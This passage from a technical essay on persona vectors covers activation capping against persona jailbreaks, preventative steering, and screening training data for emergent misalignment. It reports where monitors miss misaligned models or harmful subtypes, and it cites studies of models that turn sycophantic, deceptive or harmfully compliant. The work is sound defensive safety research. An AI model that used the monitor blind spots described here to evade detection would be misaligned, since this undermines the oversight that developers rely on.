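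Harmless training can also look like harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, yet fewer than 0.5% of the model's answers became misaligned.

The more flexible monitor still depended on examples of harm. It missed 7.6% of dangerous copies when Nghiem and colleagues withheld three datasets of harmful advice from its setup, and 68% when they also withheld the extreme-sports data. It also failed to detect models that were already misaligned when training began, perhaps because it measures change from that point.

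### Capping persona drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues measured it along the Assistant Axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default character during coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before.

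To limit drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis is below a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $\tau$ is 2, an activation with a projection of 0.5 moves 1.5 units towards the assistant, while one with a projection of 3 does not move. Ordinary steering would move both by the same amount.

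They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 projections from responses by the assistant and other characters. This was close to the average for the assistant's own responses, so they presumably counted percentiles from the assistant's end of the axis. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that give a model a different character so that it will comply with harmful requests. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Even after a 60% reduction, an attack that had worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the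 cap's settings using the same attacks and benchmarks, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

This use assumes little about the shape of a persona. The assistant must have a meaningful centre, and harmful personas must lie beyond the threshold. The average of many roles at the other end of the axis matters little, because the cap never pushes towards it.

The threshold is also stricter than it may sound. If the assistant's projections are normally distributed around $\tau$, the cap changes half of its ordinary activations, and the average push across all of them, including the unchanged half, is 0.4 standard deviations. The benchmarks showed no damage, which is good evidence that small pushes towards a well-sampled centre are safe.

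The axis is much less informative about the kind of character a model has drifted towards. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of 275 roles in the first turn of a conversation, then made a harmful request in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful responses at only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. Roles near the assistant rarely led to harmful responses, but distant roles varied. "Angel" and "demon" were at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful responses.

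A cap therefore treats an angel and a demon alike, even though the angel is harmless. This would hurt users who want the model to play a character. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant, and none of their four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. The cap could also miss a careless adviser who sounds like a professional consultant, since consultants lie near the assistant's end of the axis.

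A threshold corrects the amount of steering but not its direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared constant steering with two selective methods that change only the tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. All three substantially restored honesty in models whose system prompts told them to deceive. The selective methods preserved general abilities better and led to less repetition in long conversations. But if the vector points the wrong way for some inputs, a selective method will still push those inputs the wrong way whenever they fall below the threshold.

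### Adding the trait during training

In preventative steering, researchers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model, then remove it before the model is used. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector supplies the shift toward the trait that the training data would otherwise cause, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

A simple formula describes the idea. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift $s$ in the activations, and researchers supply $c\,v$ during training. The model then has to learn only the remainder:

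$$\delta = s - c\,v$$

$\delta$ is the change left in the model after the vector is removed. If $s = v$ and $c = 1$, nothing remains. The formula assumes that training produces a constant shift. This is only an approximation, but the formula explains several experimental results.

The best of these comes from Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79%, while subtracting the vector after training reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved general knowledge better.

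When Chen and Arditi used the method on harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The formula predicts a fall, because with $s = 0$ the model learns $-c\,v$. Lower sycophancy is not the same as good judgement. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, a 2026 study of advice from language models, steering against the sycophancy vector raised the rate of warranted disagreement only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a vector made from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, though unwarranted disagreement also rose from 1% to 5%.

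The formula also explains why the opposite intervention can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, subtracted a misalignment direction while they trained models on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random directions did not raise the rate. With a negative $c$, the model has to learn a larger shift towards misalignment to fit the same data, and the extra shift remains when the subtraction stops. Nadaf avoided this by removing the persona directions from the activations entirely during training, so that shifting along them could not help the model fit the data.

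If harmful characters form clusters, even steering with the right sign gives poor protection. In the earlier example with villains at (1, 4) and manipulators at (1, −4), the averaged evil vector is (1, 0). If the training data consist of villains, $s = (1, 4)$. Adding the averaged vector leaves $\delta = (0, 4)$, which is 1 unit from the villains and 4 units from neutral responses, so the model would learn nearly all of the villain's character.

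In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found side effects that tests of general knowledge had missed. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and steered one layer during training. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Trait | Model | Trait score after steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
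|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. One plausible reason is that a hallucinating model answers questions it should decline, so the averaged vector partly represents a willingness to answer anything. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers also seems to have weakened refusals by itself, so much of the vector's effect may have been to undo that damage.

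The side effect happened to improve safety for hallucination, but for sycophancy the benchmark results were mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests from another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, while compliance on HarmBench did not change. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and general knowledge changed by at most about 2 percentage points on the scale Tang and colleagues report. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Steering only one layer may also explain why the traits remained so strong, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

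Steering a finished model also commonly causes side effects of this kind. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports significant effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested. Many followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so a vector for almost any trait may also change how much the model writes.

### Screening training data

Persona vectors can also predict the effects of training data before anyone trains on them. For each prompt $x_i$, researchers compare the response in the dataset, $y_i$, with the response the model would give by itself, $y_i'$, and average the differences along the vector:

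$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\bigr)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A positive value suggests that training will strengthen the trait. Anthropic reports that this method predicted well which of its test datasets would cause which traits. It also worked on a large set of real conversations, where models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. This held even after a language model removed examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were not obviously bad, such as romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

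Averaging scores over a dataset can hide harmful examples when the vector comes from only one subtype. In the same example, the average villain scores 4.12 on a vector made only from villains and the average manipulator scores −3.64, so a dataset with equal numbers of each would average only 0.24. Scoring examples separately would identify the villains, but filtering them out would leave the manipulators in the dataset.

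*Concept Influence* (2026) ranks training examples by their estimated effect on a trait and finds that examples from the same harmful category can differ in how much misalignment they cause. A category with a low average score may therefore still contain examples that should be removed.

Screening also depends on researchers choosing the right traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of writing training data that teach a model false facts. Of eight persona vectors, only the one for sycophancy distinguished the two kinds of data for all seven facts. Even that result is hard to interpret because the instructions for writing one kind of data required the model to assert the claim without qualification. The vector may have detected this compliant style rather than the misalignment that training caused. All eight vectors had perfectly separated held-out examples of their own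 traits, so passing that test did not show that they would be useful for screening.

Harmful subject matter can cause false alarms. Vetter and colleagues traced features linked to emergent misalignment back to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of averaged vectors, but an averaged evil vector could plausibly produce the same false alarms, since a page about a villain and a response by a villain have much in common.

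Alternatively, a language model can read the training data and predict what a model trained on it will learn. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses such forecasts to help a classifier decide which examples to remove. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, training on the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 without filtering and 0.12 with a classifier that had no forecasts. Training on a random half of the data raised it by 0.21, so these small differences may partly be noise. Still, a written forecast can describe a problem for which nobody has made a vector.

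### When an average is good enough

An average is reasonable for keeping a model near one default that researchers have sampled thoroughly. Lu and colleagues had 1,200 responses from each model's default assistant, and the assistant is the character the model plays most often. The cap also doesn't depend on all harmful characters being alike.

Some direct evidence suggests that harmless characters have a clearer centre than harmful ones. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) made vectors for honest, deceptive, sycophantic and critical characters in a small Llama model. The harmless characters seemed to cluster near the default assistant, and more tightly than the harmful ones did. With only 5 to 8 characters in each group, this is suggestive at best, but it supports steering towards the centre of the good characters instead of away from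 an average of the bad ones.

An averaged vector can also be adequate for detecting harm if its errors have minor consequences. A monitor with many false alarms can still help decide which training copies to test in full. It should not be the only safeguard, and a low score should not count as proof of safety. Preventative steering and data filters need stronger evidence because they change the model, and their mistakes may go unnoticed until after training.

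### A sequence of tests

Researchers can test a vector before they rely on it, starting with responses they already have and ending with the comparisons that take more work. They should choose acceptable error rates in advance, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

1. Measure directional agreement for each example, using a vector made from the other examples. If agreement is low, compare vectors from two random halves of the data. Vectors that differ between halves call for more data. If they match, look for groups of examples that point in different directions. Geometry alone is a moderate guide, since Zeng and colleagues obtained rank correlations of only about 0.6 when they used vector geometry to screen 32 traits. They recommend behavioural tests as the main screen.

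2. Check for clusters among the individual responses, and compare the result with artificial data that have the same covariance but no groups. Then train a probe on one cluster and test it on another. Mahadik and Skapars found that five sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. A result like this calls for a separate centroid for each group. They caution that the groups could come from how they constructed the vectors, so the check should include prompts from more than one source.

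3. Leave out one subtype, such as manipulators, and make the vector again without it. If the monitor misses the subtype, researchers should give it its own vector, because adding a few examples to the average may change little. They also need enough test cases. Even if the monitor catches all of 100 manipulators, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

4. Count the inputs that steering moves the wrong way. This requires several responses per input, with and without steering. Suppose steering truly improves every score by 10 points, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. With one response in each condition, 24% of inputs will seem to get worse, but with ten in each condition only about 1% will. If some inputs consistently get worse and researchers can recognise them in advance, they should switch steering off for those inputs. If they cannot, they should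 use the vector only for monitoring. They should run several safety benchmarks at the same time, because Tang and colleagues' results show that one can improve while another gets worse.

5. Extract the vector again under other personas, including at least one produced by training. If the original vector still separates the trait but the scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough. If it no longer separates the trait, each persona needs its own vector. Nghiem and colleagues' random forest missed every dangerous copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until they set it up again with data from that model, which reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Transfer can also succeed, as Herbster and colleagues found when an honesty vector from an ordinary model restored honesty in an emergently misaligned one.

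6. Compare the vector with a nearest-neighbour probe, a probe with several centroids, and a linear probe corrected for covariance. All of them should use the same training data and allow the same rate of false alarms on new prompts. If only the corrected linear probe does better, one direction is still enough for monitoring. If the methods with several reference points do better on subtypes left out of training, the monitor should use one of them. That is not a reason to change how researchers steer, which needs its own comparison.

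Passing these tests before an intervention does not guarantee that the intervention will remove the trait. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, then added small amounts of those directions back to its activations. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. A prompt that invited bad behaviour also made misaligned answers more likely again. Researchers should therefore repeat the behavioural tests after the intervention, using both neutral prompts and prompts that encourage the trait.

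When the tests disagree, behavioural results should count for more than geometric ones. A vector with low directional agreement is worth keeping if it detects the subtypes left out of its training and moves few inputs the wrong way, since noise alone can lower agreement. A vector that has high agreement but misses a dangerous subtype needs a second monitor, even if it performs well on the examples used to build it.
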